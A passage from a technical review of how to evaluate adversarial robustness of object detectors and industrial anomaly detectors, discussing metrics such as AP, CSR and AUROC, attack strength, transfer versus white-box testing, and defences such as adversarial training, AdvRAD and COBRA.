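The opposite failure can also leave AP unchanged. If an attack lowers the confidences of the two cars to 0.3 and 0.2 without adding false boxes, their order stays the same and AP is still 1, but at a threshold of 0.4 the detector reports neither car. In a full test set, false boxes from other images would probably rank above these two cars and lower AP somewhat, but that drop does not depend on the threshold. A tester who knows the threshold should therefore report recall and the number of false boxes at that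 threshold as well as AP.

How much an attack lowers AP also depends on the IoU threshold for a correct detection. Tests on Pascal VOC usually use a threshold of 0.5, while the main COCO score averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, attacked a robustly trained Faster R-CNN on COCO by increasing only the loss for box positions. AP fell from 49.3% to 40.5% at a threshold of 0.5, a relative drop of 18%, and from 31.6% to 17.0% at 0.75, a relative drop of 46%. Many boxes had moved far enough to miss the 0.75 threshold but still met the 0.5 threshold.

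### One ranking for the whole test set

Testers compute AP from a single ranking of all the boxes of a class in the test set, so, as with mean IoU in segmentation, the attack that does the most damage to one image may not lower the final score the most. In the following example, two images each contain one car, and the tester has run attacks A and B on the first.

| Image | Attack | Confidence of the correct box | False boxes | AP of the image alone |
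|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 | One at 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1 | B | 0.30 | None | 1.00 |
| 2 | Same in both cases | 0.80 | Eighteen at 0.50 | 1.00 |

Attack A does more damage on image 1 alone, where attack B leaves the AP at 1, but B does more damage when the detections from both images are ranked together. In the joint ranking with A, one false box comes first, followed by both cars, and the interpolated AP is 0.67. With B, the car in image 2 comes first, but the car in image 1 drops below the eighteen false boxes to twentieth place. Precision there is 2/20, so the AP is the average of 1 and 0.1, or 0.55.

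A tester could adapt the greedy search that Croce and colleagues use for segmentation. Instead of pixel counts, the search would store each box's class, confidence and whether it is correct. Whether a box is correct depends only on its own image, so switching an image to another attack changes the ranking of the boxes but not whether each stored box is correct. As in segmentation, the search may miss the best combination of attacks.

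Recall at a fixed threshold is easier to combine across attacks because the number of real objects doesn't change. For each image, the tester can keep the attack that leaves the fewest objects found, and the sum of these counts is the exact minimum over the attacks tried. The tester can also total the false boxes by keeping the largest count for each image. The two totals may rely on different attacks for the same image, so they may not describe a single set of attacked images.

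### Separating location from class

A fall in mAP doesn't reveal whether the detector missed objects, invented them or gave them the wrong class. In their February 2026 benchmark, Winter and colleagues add two scores to help tell these errors apart. AP_loc is AP computed after merging all classes into one, so a car labelled "bus" still counts as found. The classification success ratio (CSR) is

CSR = Σ_c TP_c / N_GT

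where N_GT is the number of real objects in the test set and TP_c is the number of objects of class c that the detector both locates and labels correctly. For each object, the tester takes the most confident box with a high enough IoU and checks its class.

The table gives these scores for the photograph with two cars. The last column shows what a user would see at a confidence threshold of 0.6.

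| Result of the attack | AP | AP_loc | CSR | Output at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight false cars at 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | Two real cars, eight false ones |
| Eight false cars at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Two real cars |
| Both cars labelled "bus" | 0 | 1 | 0 | Two buses |
| One car missed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | One real car |
| Confidences lowered to 0.3 and 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |

Unlike AP alone, AP_loc and CSR distinguish invented objects from wrong labels. But they still give a perfect score in the last row, where the user gets no boxes.

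A missed object lowers CSR just as a mislabelled one does, because N_GT includes both, although Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures. Their matching rule can also make CSR lower than recall over all classes combined, which they treat as equivalent. If a car has a "truck" box at 0.8 and a correct "car" box at 0.6, ordinary recall counts the car as found, while CSR uses only the "truck" box. CSR is useful mainly in comparison with AP_loc. When AP_loc is far lower than CSR, the detector must be ranking false boxes above many of the objects it finds. When CSR falls much more than AP_loc, wrong labels are the likely cause.

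### Seven detectors and four attacks

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already called for standardised evaluation protocols. Winter and colleagues tested seven COCO-trained detectors on the VOC2007 test set, requiring an IoU of 0.5 for all three scores.

The benchmark uses four attacks with public code. CAA and EBAD try to make the detector assign wrong classes. CAA exploits the fact that certain objects usually appear together, and computes its perturbation on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN at once. EBAD also combines several models, and adjusts the weight of each according to the loss of a "victim" model that it queries. OSFD distorts the features inside a network without aiming for a particular error. Phantom Sponges creates false boxes. The benchmark has no attack designed to make objects disappear, because the testers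 found no recent one with available code.

The table gives the relative loss of mAP in per cent. CAA and EBAD use a setting of 30, and the victim model for EBAD is YOLOv3. Each OSFD column is labelled with the model on which the testers computed the perturbation. Mask R-CNN and DINO have Swin backbones, which are vision transformers.

| Detector | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD, YOLOv3 | OSFD, Faster R-CNN | OSFD, Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
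|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| DETR | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

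OSFD did by far the most damage overall. It cut mAP by 67% to 99% on every detector except DINO, where the loss was 15% to 40%. It took 44 seconds per image, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA.

The additional scores show that the attacks cause different errors. With Faster R-CNN as the victim, EBAD reduced mAP to 26.1% but AP_loc only from 82.7% to 66.1%, so most of the damage came from wrong labels. OSFD images computed on YOLOv3 left Faster R-CNN with an AP_loc of 4.0% and a CSR of 30.5%. If the correct boxes behind that 30.5% had ranked above all the false ones, AP_loc would have been at least 30%. The eight invented cars had the same effect on a smaller scale. The published AP_loc and CSR values for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical under every attack, probably because of a copying error, so neither set is safe to use.

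The attacks also had different perturbation budgets. EBAD's setting limits the total change to a colour value, while CAA's limits the change at each step. OSFD ran at a setting of 5 but changed some colour values by 7 levels. The table therefore compares attacks as their inventors configured them, and no row gives the worst case over a single stated set of allowed changes.

Winter and colleagues try to make the comparison fairer by measuring how visible the changes are, using LPIPS, a distance between two images based on the internal features of a trained network. OSFD changed colour values by at most 7 levels but had an LPIPS of 0.19, while EBAD at 10 levels had only 0.11. The largest change to a colour value is therefore a poor guide to what people notice. But LPIPS measured afterwards only describes the images that an attack produced, so a worst-case test has to limit visible change during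 the search itself.

### DINO under transfer and white-box attack

DINO looks much more robust than the other detectors in this benchmark, but none of the four attacks used DINO's gradients, and every DINO result comes from a perturbation computed on another model. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors such as DINO, but they acknowledge that this setup partly explains why the newest detectors did well.

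DINO with the same Swin-L backbone did far worse under white-box attack. The strongest attack by Jayasundara and colleagues reduced its COCO mAP to 1.4%, a loss of about 97%, at a budget close to OSFD's 7 levels. The two studies used different test images and IoU requirements, but these differences probably don't explain the gap between losses of 40% and 97%. DINO's worst-case performance is therefore close to zero, even though it resisted the transferred perturbations fairly well.

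Even the claim about transfer is supported only by DINO, which also differs from the other models in accuracy and backbone size. DETR is also a transformer, but it lost about 90% of its mAP to OSFD in all three columns, although it was never a source model. Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone, lost 78% to 86% when the perturbation came from YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN.

The choice of source model is a better explanation. The perturbations that hurt DINO most came from Mask R-CNN, the only source that, like DINO, had a Swin backbone. Li and colleagues tested this directly on adversarially trained detectors that combined three detection methods with two backbones. Perturbations transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone than between detectors with the same detection method. Jayasundara and colleagues also report transfer in both directions between DETR and DINO when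 both have a ResNet-50 backbone. Nazeri and colleagues found that perturbations transferred readily among variants of DETR but much less well to Faster R-CNN. A transfer test of DINO should therefore include a source with a similar encoder and backbone. Otherwise, a high score may only mean that the source was a poor substitute.

### The same attack in a different test set-up

Before choosing their four attacks, Winter and colleagues tried TOG and AFOG, two attacks that use the detector's gradients. They rejected both because small differences in the test set-up removed most of the attacks' effect.

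They ran TOG on the YOLOv3 model in its own software, then tested the attacked images on that model and on the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used toolbox. The table gives mAP in per cent.

| YOLOv3 implementation | Clean | Untargeted | Invented objects | Missed objects | Second most probable class | Least probable class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG's own | 78.72 | 1.88 | 37.09 | 17.22 | 20.53 | 16.44 |
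| MMDetection | 75.84 | 59.47 | 68.15 | 66.87 | 70.24 | 69.68 |

The two models share a name and an architecture but have different weights and software. TOG is therefore a transfer attack on the MMDetection model, and 59.47% is not that model's worst-case score. A tester makes the same mistake by running a new detector on downloaded attack images and treating the result as a worst-case score, even if the images were made using a detector with the same name and architecture.

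The first row also doesn't match the original results. On YOLOv3, Chow and colleagues reported an mAP of 0.31% for attacks that cause missed objects and 1.41% for attacks that cause false detections. Winter and colleagues measured 17.22% and 37.09%, even though they used TOG's own implementation. The clean scores also differ (83.43% compared with 78.72%), so the two groups probably prepared or scored the images differently.

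The AFOG attack, which changed colour values by up to 30 levels, reduced DETR's mAP to 13.23% when the attacked images stayed at the size used during the attack. When the testers resized the images to their original dimensions, the same model's mAP rose to 66.56%. Resizing averages neighbouring colour values, so changes that alternate from pixel to pixel partly cancel out.

This makes AFOG a poor choice for a transfer benchmark, but it doesn't make DETR robust to perturbations of full-size images. Common resizing methods compute weighted averages, which gradients can pass through, so an adaptive attack could include the resizing in every step and search for a change that remains after it. The tester should therefore apply the budget to the image as it enters the real system and compute the gradient through all later processing. As early as 2020, *Understanding Object Detection Through An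 Adversarial Lens* treated transfer between input resolutions as something to measure separately.

### Adversarial training with stored attacks

Adversarial training is the most studied defence for detectors. Winter and colleagues tried it on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. They took models pretrained on COCO and fine-tuned them on attacked images from the VOC2007 training and validation sets. The next table gives the resulting mAP of YOLOv3, in per cent. They set CAA to 30 and EBAD to 50, and generated the OSFD images using YOLOv3.

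| Further training on | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA images | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD images | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD images | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

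Training on OSFD images raised mAP under OSFD from 6.6% to 69.1% and lowered mAP on clean images by only 2.3 points. Adding some EBAD images kept almost all of this gain and raised mAP under EBAD by 11 points. Training on one quarter CAA images and three quarters clean images, instead of CAA images alone, lowered mAP under OSFD from 53.0% to 23.0% and raised clean mAP by just 2 points. Winter and colleagues recommend training entirely on attacked images, using a mix of strong attacks that cause different kinds of error.

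There are good reasons to doubt that these scores are close to the worst case. Winter and colleagues do not say that they computed new attacks for each defended detector, and the results suggest that they reused perturbations made for the original one. Further training on clean images alone raised the score under EBAD at a setting of 10 from 22.0% to 48.7%. Such training gives little protection against a new white-box attack, but it changes the model's weights, which makes an old perturbation less effective.

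Some defended detectors scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The YOLOv3 trained on EBAD images had an mAP of 68.7% on clean images and 70.0% under EBAD at a setting of 10. The worst-case score can't exceed the clean score, because the unchanged image is always in the allowed set. The clean score is therefore a tighter upper bound on the worst case than the 70.0%, which adds no information. The experiment shows that the defended detectors cope with the kinds of perturbation they saw in training, but it gives little evidence of how they would perform against an attack that uses their own gradients.

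### Robust backbones and fresh white-box attacks

Li and colleagues computed a new white-box attack for every detector they tested. They ran PGD for 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, on three objectives: the classification loss alone, the box loss alone, and a sum of both that corrects for unequal numbers of objects per class. Earlier studies had used steps as large as the whole budget, but Li and colleagues tried four sizes and found that a quarter of the budget did the most damage. The best step size varies between detectors, since Nazeri and colleagues' attacks on detection transformers worked better with very large steps.

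One defence lost nearly all of its reported accuracy under attack when Li and colleagues changed the attack's step size. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) presents a detector with a component that distinguishes attacked images from clean ones, so that the network can process them differently. The paper claims an AP of 41.5% on Pascal VOC under an attack on the classification loss with a budget of 8/255. Li and colleagues used the published code and weights, kept the same budget and changed only the step size. AP fell to 0.7%, slightly below the 1.3% of an undefended detector. They found that the component recognised large perturbations but that several small updates easily evaded it.

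Other defences were more robust but showed no advantage over the simplest method. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) had extended adversarial training from classifiers to detectors, allowing for the fact that the classification and box losses can conflict. A Faster R-CNN trained this way for Pascal VOC had an AP of 18.2% under the attack on the classification loss, compared with 19.0% after adversarial training on the ordinary sum of losses.

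The greater improvement came from the backbone, which developers usually train first as an ImageNet classifier. Li and colleagues started with an adversarially trained classifier, then trained the whole detector on attacked images. They used each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the model's weights, so training took about as long as ordinary training. On Pascal VOC, this gave almost the same robustness as full adversarial training with 10 attack steps (32.2% compared with 32.4%).

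The backbone's learning rate strongly affected robustness. At a tenth of the normal rate, AP under the attack on the classification loss was 32.2%. At the normal rate it was 21.2%, little better than the 20.0% for a backbone with ordinary pre-training. Large updates apparently erase the robustness that the classifier had learned. Ten times as much adversarial training with an ordinary backbone still gave a much worse result than starting from a robust one.

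Each cell in the following table gives the clean AP on COCO, then the lowest AP under the three attacks at 4/255. AP is in per cent, with a required IoU of 0.5. DN-DETR is a variant of DETR that trains faster, and ConvNeXt-T is a newer backbone about the same size as ResNet-50.

| Detector | Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | Adversarial training, ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarial training, robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial training, robust ConvNeXt-T |
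|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.0 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 16.6 | 46.6 / 24.0 | 53.8 / 30.4 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 17.5 | 49.1 / 27.4 | 52.0 / 30.9 |

A robust backbone improved both the clean and the attacked scores of all three detectors. The three work in very different ways, but their attacked scores differ by at most 3.4 points when they share a robust backbone. DN-DETR's transformer design gives it no special resistance, and without adversarial training its attacked score falls to 0.2%. Croce and colleagues found a similar benefit for segmentation when they started from a robust classifier.

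Small objects remain harder to detect under attack than large ones. On the Faster R-CNN with a robust ResNet-50, the attack on the classification loss reduced COCO's stricter AP from 40.7% to 22.2% for large objects and from 15.0% to 5.6% for small ones. The detector kept 55% of its score on large objects but only 37% on small ones. For all three detectors, most errors were missed objects and background mistaken for objects.

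These scores are also only upper bounds, which a stronger test would probably lower. All three attacks maximise training losses, and none is designed specifically to make objects disappear. Li and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack because it was slow on detectors and some of its parts only suit classification. Twenty steps may also be too few against a robustly trained detector, just as ten steps were too few in segmentation.

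Even so, the scores from Li and colleagues are more informative estimates of the worst case than the much higher scores from Winter and colleagues. Both groups tested a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on the VOC2007 test set, with a required IoU of 0.5. Winter and colleagues trained their detector on OSFD images, and it scored 67.4% under OSFD with changes of up to about 7 levels. Li and colleagues' best score with this architecture and the standard training length was 32.2%, with changes of up to 8 levels. The training data and methods differ, so the first detector could be more robust, but its higher score is more likely due to the weaker test. Running the 20-step attack on that detector would show which explanation is right.

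## Attacking and scoring anomaly detectors

An attack on an anomaly detector only has to raise or lower one number, the anomaly score. With AUROC as the measure, a tester can therefore find the worst combination of attacked images without the greedy search that mean IoU and average precision require. Testing is still difficult because many detectors compute the score in ways that give an attack poor gradients, and because some defects are so faint that a permitted change can remove them.

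### Four ways to compute the score

Some detectors try to reproduce the image. The developer trains a network on normal images only, often an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then restores it. The network reproduces normal images well but tends to paint over defects, which it has never learned to draw. The score is the reconstruction error,

A(x) = ‖x − R(x)‖

where R(x) is the reconstruction. Gradients pass through an ordinary autoencoder without trouble. They become unreliable if the detector adds random noise first, and hard to compute if it finds the reconstruction by running an optimisation loop of its own.

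Other detectors compare features. A network trained on other pictures turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and the detector stores the vectors of normal images in a memory bank M. The score of a patch with vector p is its distance to the nearest stored vector:

A(p) = min over m ∈ M of d(p, m)

The score of the whole image is usually the highest patch score or the average of the highest few.

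The nearest-neighbour search makes it harder for an attack to raise the score. Suppose a patch lies 0.30 from stored vector a and 0.31 from b, so its score is 0.30. The gradient points away from a, but a step in that direction might change the distances to 0.32 and 0.29, lowering the score to 0.29. The next gradient then points away from b, back to where the patch came from. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, consider these gradients too noisy for standard attacks. Lowering a score is easier, because any step towards the nearest stored vector reduces the minimum distance.

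Detectors such as WinCLIP compare the image with text. They use CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, which represents images and sentences in the same feature space. If s_n is the image's similarity to "a flawless bottle" and s_a its similarity to "a damaged bottle", a typical score is

A = e^(s_a/τ) / ( e^(s_a/τ) + e^(s_n/τ) )

where τ is a small constant. If τ is very small, A can round to 0 or 1 and the gradient disappears, just as it does when a classifier's logits are too large. The tester can avoid this by attacking s_a − s_n, which ranks the images in the same order.

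A detector can find unknown objects on the road by using the uncertainty of a segmentation model. The model assigns each pixel to one of a fixed list of classes, and a sofa lying in the lane belongs to none of them. A common score for each pixel is 1 minus the probability of the most likely class. A pixel labeled "road" with a probability of 0.97 scores 0.03, and one labeled "vehicle" with a probability of 0.40 scores 0.60. Where the model is almost certain, the gradient of this score is close to zero, so an attack meant to cause false alarms on clear road makes slow progress at first. Using the logits instead of the probabilities reduces this problem.

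The segmentation losses that work well against label maps don't suit attacks on anomaly detectors. An attack that makes the model confidently label clear road as pavement changes the label but doesn't trigger an alarm, because the uncertainty stays low.

### Hiding anomalies and raising false alarms

PGD needs only a sign to work in both directions. With y = +1 for a normal image and y = −1 for an anomalous one, each step is

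xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + y · α · sign(∇ₓ A(xₜ)) )

so the attack raises the scores of normal images and lowers those of anomalous ones. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, recount that Goodge and colleagues had attacked only anomalous inputs, and that Lo and colleagues later extended the attack to normal ones.

To see how much this difference matters, suppose three normal images score 1, 2 and 3, three anomalous images score 4, 5 and 6, and an attack can move each score by up to 2. The table shows the AUROC, with ties counting as half, and the errors that result from raising an alarm for every score above 3.5.

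| Images attacked | Normal scores | Anomalous scores | AUROC | Missed anomalies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Anomalous only | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.78 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Normal only | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.78 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Both | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.22 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

A one-sided attack lowers AUROC by 0.22, but a two-sided attack lowers it by 0.78, far more than twice as much. The two groups start one point apart, so the first two points of movement make them overlap only slightly, while the next two reverse most of the ranking. Attacking only the anomalies can be reasonable, for example if the only concern is a supplier who wants to hide defects, but the resulting AUROC is a poor guide to the two-sided worst case.

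AUROC also doesn't distinguish missed anomalies from false alarms. It is 0.78 in both the second and third rows, although one factory ships two defective parts and the other stops its line twice unnecessarily. A tester should therefore set a threshold on clean validation images, keep it fixed, and report the miss rate and false-alarm rate under attack. The miss rate depends only on the anomalous images and the false-alarm rate only on the normal ones, so the exact worst case over the attacks tried can be computed separately for each.

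A common measure, the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of anomalies, does not answer this question because it sets a new threshold for the attacked scores. The user of a deployed detector can't adjust the threshold after seeing the attack. In the last row of the table, catching all three anomalies would need a threshold below 2, and every normal image would then cause a false alarm. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) reports this measure for its robust detector, COBRA. On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial objects and textures in 15 categories, the rate rises from 18.5% on clean images to 36.8% under attack.

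### Choosing the worst attack for each image

Let a₁ to aₙ be the scores of the anomalous images and b₁ to bₘ those of the normal ones. Then

AUROC = (1/(n·m)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ h(aᵢ − bⱼ)

where h is 1 for a positive difference, ½ for zero and 0 for a negative one. Since h never falls as the difference grows, lowering any aᵢ or raising any bⱼ can never increase the AUROC, whatever the other scores are. The tester can therefore keep the lowest score that any attack reached for each anomalous image and the highest for each normal image. The resulting AUROC is the exact minimum over the attacks tried.

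AutoAttack normally saves compute by skipping images on which an earlier attack has already succeeded. But an anomaly score can always move further, so every attack has to run on every image.

The same rule provides two checks on published results. First, as with object detectors, the worst-case score can't be higher than the clean one. Second, an attack with an unlimited budget could turn every anomalous image into the lowest-scoring image and every normal image into the highest-scoring one, which would bring the AUROC to 0 unless the detector gave every image the same score. If the AUROC levels off at 0.5 or more however large the budget becomes, the attack has failed.

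When a detector uses randomness, its scores vary from run to run, so the lowest of ten results may reflect chance instead of a better perturbation. The tester should score the chosen image again with fresh random numbers, preferably several times, before computing AUROC.

### One perturbation for all pixels

Many detectors also output a map that shows where the defect is. Pixel-level AUROC compares the scores of all the defective pixels in the test set with those of all the sound ones. Lowering a single defective pixel's score still either lowers the AUROC or leaves it unchanged. But one perturbation affects all the pixel scores in an image together, so the tester can't choose the worst score for each pixel separately.

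Suppose image 1 has one defective pixel and one sound pixel, and the tester has run attacks A and B on it. Image 2 has two pixels, both scoring 4.5. The last two columns give the AUROC over both images.

| Attack on image 1 | Defective pixel | Sound pixel | AUROC if both pixels in image 2 are defective | AUROC if both are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

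Attack B is worse if image 2 shows a defect, and otherwise attack A is. A tester who combined the score of 4 from attack A with the score of 5 from attack B would get a lower AUROC than either attack gives, but no single attacked image produces both scores. Finding the worst pixel-level AUROC therefore requires a greedy search like the one for mean IoU.

The map and the image score can also require opposite changes. Khan and Krawczyk attack the map by maximising

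L = (mean score of sound patches) − (mean score of defective patches)

Suppose the defective patches in an image score 0.6 and the sound patches score 0.2. This attack might lower the defective patches to 0.3 and raise the sound ones to 0.5. The map is now wrong, but the highest scores are still 0.5, so the detector may still flag the image as anomalous. To get the part through inspection, an attack would have to keep every patch's score low.

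### Defects smaller than the budget

Cao and colleagues assume, as is usual for classifiers, that the attack's budget is too small to change the true label. This assumption is less safe for anomaly detection, because a defect may be a slight change. If a stain differs from the surrounding surface by 6 colour levels, an attack with a budget of 8/255 can erase it or paint the same stain on a sound part.

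If a sound image and a defective image differ by no more than 2ε in any colour value, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. An attack can change either image into this halfway image, to which a deterministic detector always gives the same score, so the pair can add at most ½ to the sum in the AUROC formula. With ε = 8/255, this limit applies to defects with a contrast of up to 16 levels on otherwise identical images, and with ε = 2/255, to a contrast of up to 4. Photographs of two different parts usually differ by more than that outside the defect, so the limit seldom applies exactly.

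The norm also affects whether an attack can erase a small speck. Cao and colleagues also use an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, with colour values presumably running from 0 to 1. If a five-pixel speck differs from its surroundings by 13 levels in all three colours, the difference has an ℓ2 length of (13/255) · √15, or just under 0.2. The ℓ2 attack can therefore erase the speck, whereas an ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 can reduce its contrast by only 2 levels.

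Editing a photograph can change the correct label only if the label describes the image rather than the object. A cracked brake disc is still cracked after someone alters its digital photograph, so passing it is a dangerous miss. But if the crack is no longer visible in the photograph, no detector could have found it, and the remedy is a better camera or protection for the image file. MVTec AD marks which pixels are defective, so a tester can estimate each defect's contrast and report results for the faintest ones separately.

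### Reconstruction with random noise

Without a defence, anomaly detectors fail almost completely under attack. Cao and colleagues ran two-sided PGD at 2/255 on five detectors that used reconstruction or features. The detectors' average AUROC on MVTec AD was 85.4–99.2% before the attack and 0–2.3% after it. The next table shows the AUROC, in per cent, that three defences kept on the same dataset. AdvRAD is Cao and colleagues' own detector, and the few-shot defence is by Khan and Krawczyk. The last column gives the lowest result from any other attack on the same images.

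| Defence | Budget | Clean | Main PGD test | Strongest other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRAD, all 15 categories | 2/255 | 93.9 | 81.1 | – |
| AdvRAD, four categories | 2/255 | 99.5 | 96.9 | 75.6 |
| COBRA | 2/255 | 89.1 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| Few-shot defence, four reference images | 8/255 | 97.7 | 76.2 | 67.1 |

AdvRAD grew out of a failed attempt to clean adversarial perturbations from images before inspecting them. A diffusion model can do this for classifiers by adding random noise to the image and then removing the noise. When Cao and colleagues put such a model in front of an ordinary anomaly detector, it removed the defects too. On toothbrushes, light cleaning with 25 diffusion steps gave an AUROC of 95.0% on unattacked images but only 47.8% under attack. With 300 steps, the AUROC was 36.4% even on unattacked images.

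AdvRAD uses this failure to detect anomalies. It adds 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps of noise to an image, removes the noise in a single step and compares the result with the original. The model was trained only on normal images, so its reconstruction looks normal, and any defect it removed shows up as a large difference.

Cao and colleagues attacked in both directions and adapted the attack to the random noise by averaging the gradient over 20 draws. On VisA, a dataset with 12 kinds of object, this reduced AUROC from 81.3% under plain PGD to 73.9%. They also ran AutoAttack on four MVTec AD categories. The standard version reduced the average from 96.9% to 80.1%, and a version that averages over the randomness reduced it to 75.6%. Most of the drop came from better optimisation, which suggests plain PGD was too weak. On toothbrushes alone, the score fell from 95.8% to 65.8%. The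 81.1% for all 15 categories is probably a loose upper bound too.

Against AdvRAD, the BPDA attack was weaker than PGD and left a score of 88.3% across the 15 categories. BPDA replaces steps that have no usable gradient with simple approximations. AdvRAD's single cleaning step already has a usable gradient, so an approximation can only make the attack's direction less accurate. The higher score under BPDA is therefore not evidence of robustness.

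### Training on artificial anomalies

Adversarial training is difficult for anomaly detectors because the training set contains only normal images. Training can include normal images altered to raise their anomaly scores, but not anomalies altered to lower theirs. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore make artificial anomalies for COBRA by rotating, blurring or cutting and pasting parts of normal images. They repeat the process if the result is still too similar to normal images according to a statistical model.

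They then train a network on normal images, artificial anomalies and attacked versions of both, using a form of contrastive learning. Ordinary contrastive learning pulls two slightly altered copies of an image together in feature space and pushes all other images away, including other normal ones. This can reduce the gap between normal and anomalous images. COBRA's loss puts more emphasis on separating each image from its distorted version. In simplified form it is

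L = −log [ ( e^(s₊/t) − e^(s₋/t) ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ/t) ]

where s₊ is the similarity to a slightly altered copy, s₋ the similarity to the distorted version and t a constant. The sum covers the altered copies and the other images in the batch. The complete method also trains the network to classify images as normal or distorted.

At test time, COBRA's anomaly score is the negative of the image's highest similarity to any normal training image. Mirzaei and colleagues attacked this score in both directions with 1,000 steps of PGD from 10 random starting points. COBRA, which is trained adversarially, scored 75.1% on MVTec AD under this attack, while the same detector with ordinary training fell from 95.2% to 5.8%.

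COBRA has no random step or cleaning stage to bypass, so PGD on its real score is already a fairly direct white-box test. The lowest result in the table, 74.8%, came from Adaptive AutoAttack, which, despite its name, is a general method and was not redesigned for COBRA. Mirzaei and colleagues also ran the ordinary AutoAttack, but they had to replace its difference of logits ratio with PGD, because that ratio requires at least three logits and an anomaly detector has one score. COBRA scored 77.0% against this modified ensemble, higher than the 75.1% it scored against their long PGD run. Keeping the most damaging result for each image across all the attacks would have given at most 74.8%.

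The search for the most similar training image could still mask gradients, though some evidence suggests this effect is small. When Mirzaei and colleagues instead used the output of the network's classifier as the score, which needs no search, AUROC fell from 83.1% to 72.8%, a drop similar to that for the usual score. A black-box attack on the usual score left AUROC at 83.4%, so it found no weakness that PGD had missed. A stronger check would compute perturbations against the classifier's output and test them on the similarity score.

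Some of the published results can't be worst cases, however, because the detector scored higher under attack than on clean images. COBRA's AUROC rises from 60.7% to 84.9% for carpets and from 39.9% to 99.3% for the handwritten digit 1. Using the clean score whenever it is lower would reduce the MVTec AD average only slightly, from 75.1% to 73.5%, but the attack evidently moved some scores in the wrong direction, or the two measurements differ in some other way.

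On MVTec AD, COBRA's robustness also depends strongly on the attack budget, with AUROC falling from 56.1% at 4/255 to 49.5% at 5/255 and 34.2% at 8/255. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, AUROC is almost the same at 5/255 (89.2%) and 8/255 (89.1%). This may be real robustness, since these perturbations are slight compared with the contrast between the clothes and the background. Only tests at much larger budgets would show whether the attack can lower AUROC further.

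### Surrogate gradients for a few-shot detector

Khan and Krawczyk's defence, first published in October 2025, protects a detector that needs only a handful of normal reference images. The figures here are from the 2026 revision. The detector uses DINOv2, a large vision model, without retraining it. DINOv2 divides each image into 1,024 patches, and the detector compares the patches' feature vectors with those of the reference images. The image score is the average of the highest 1% of patch scores, or about ten scores.

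The defence has two parts. The first scores eight copies of the image, seven of them shifted by random amounts of up to 7 pixels, and takes the median score for each patch. DINOv2 divides images into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so a perturbation fitted to these patches loses some of its effect when the image shifts. The second part is a small network meant to restore altered feature vectors to their original values.

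Khan and Krawczyk attack the nearest-neighbour score by training another small network to predict each patch's distance to the memory bank, then following this surrogate's gradient. On held-out data, the surrogate's predictions ranked the patches much as the true distances did, with a correlation above 0.85 in every category. But the surrogate learns from only 50 normal images, so it may be least accurate on defective patches, whose scores the attack has to lower.

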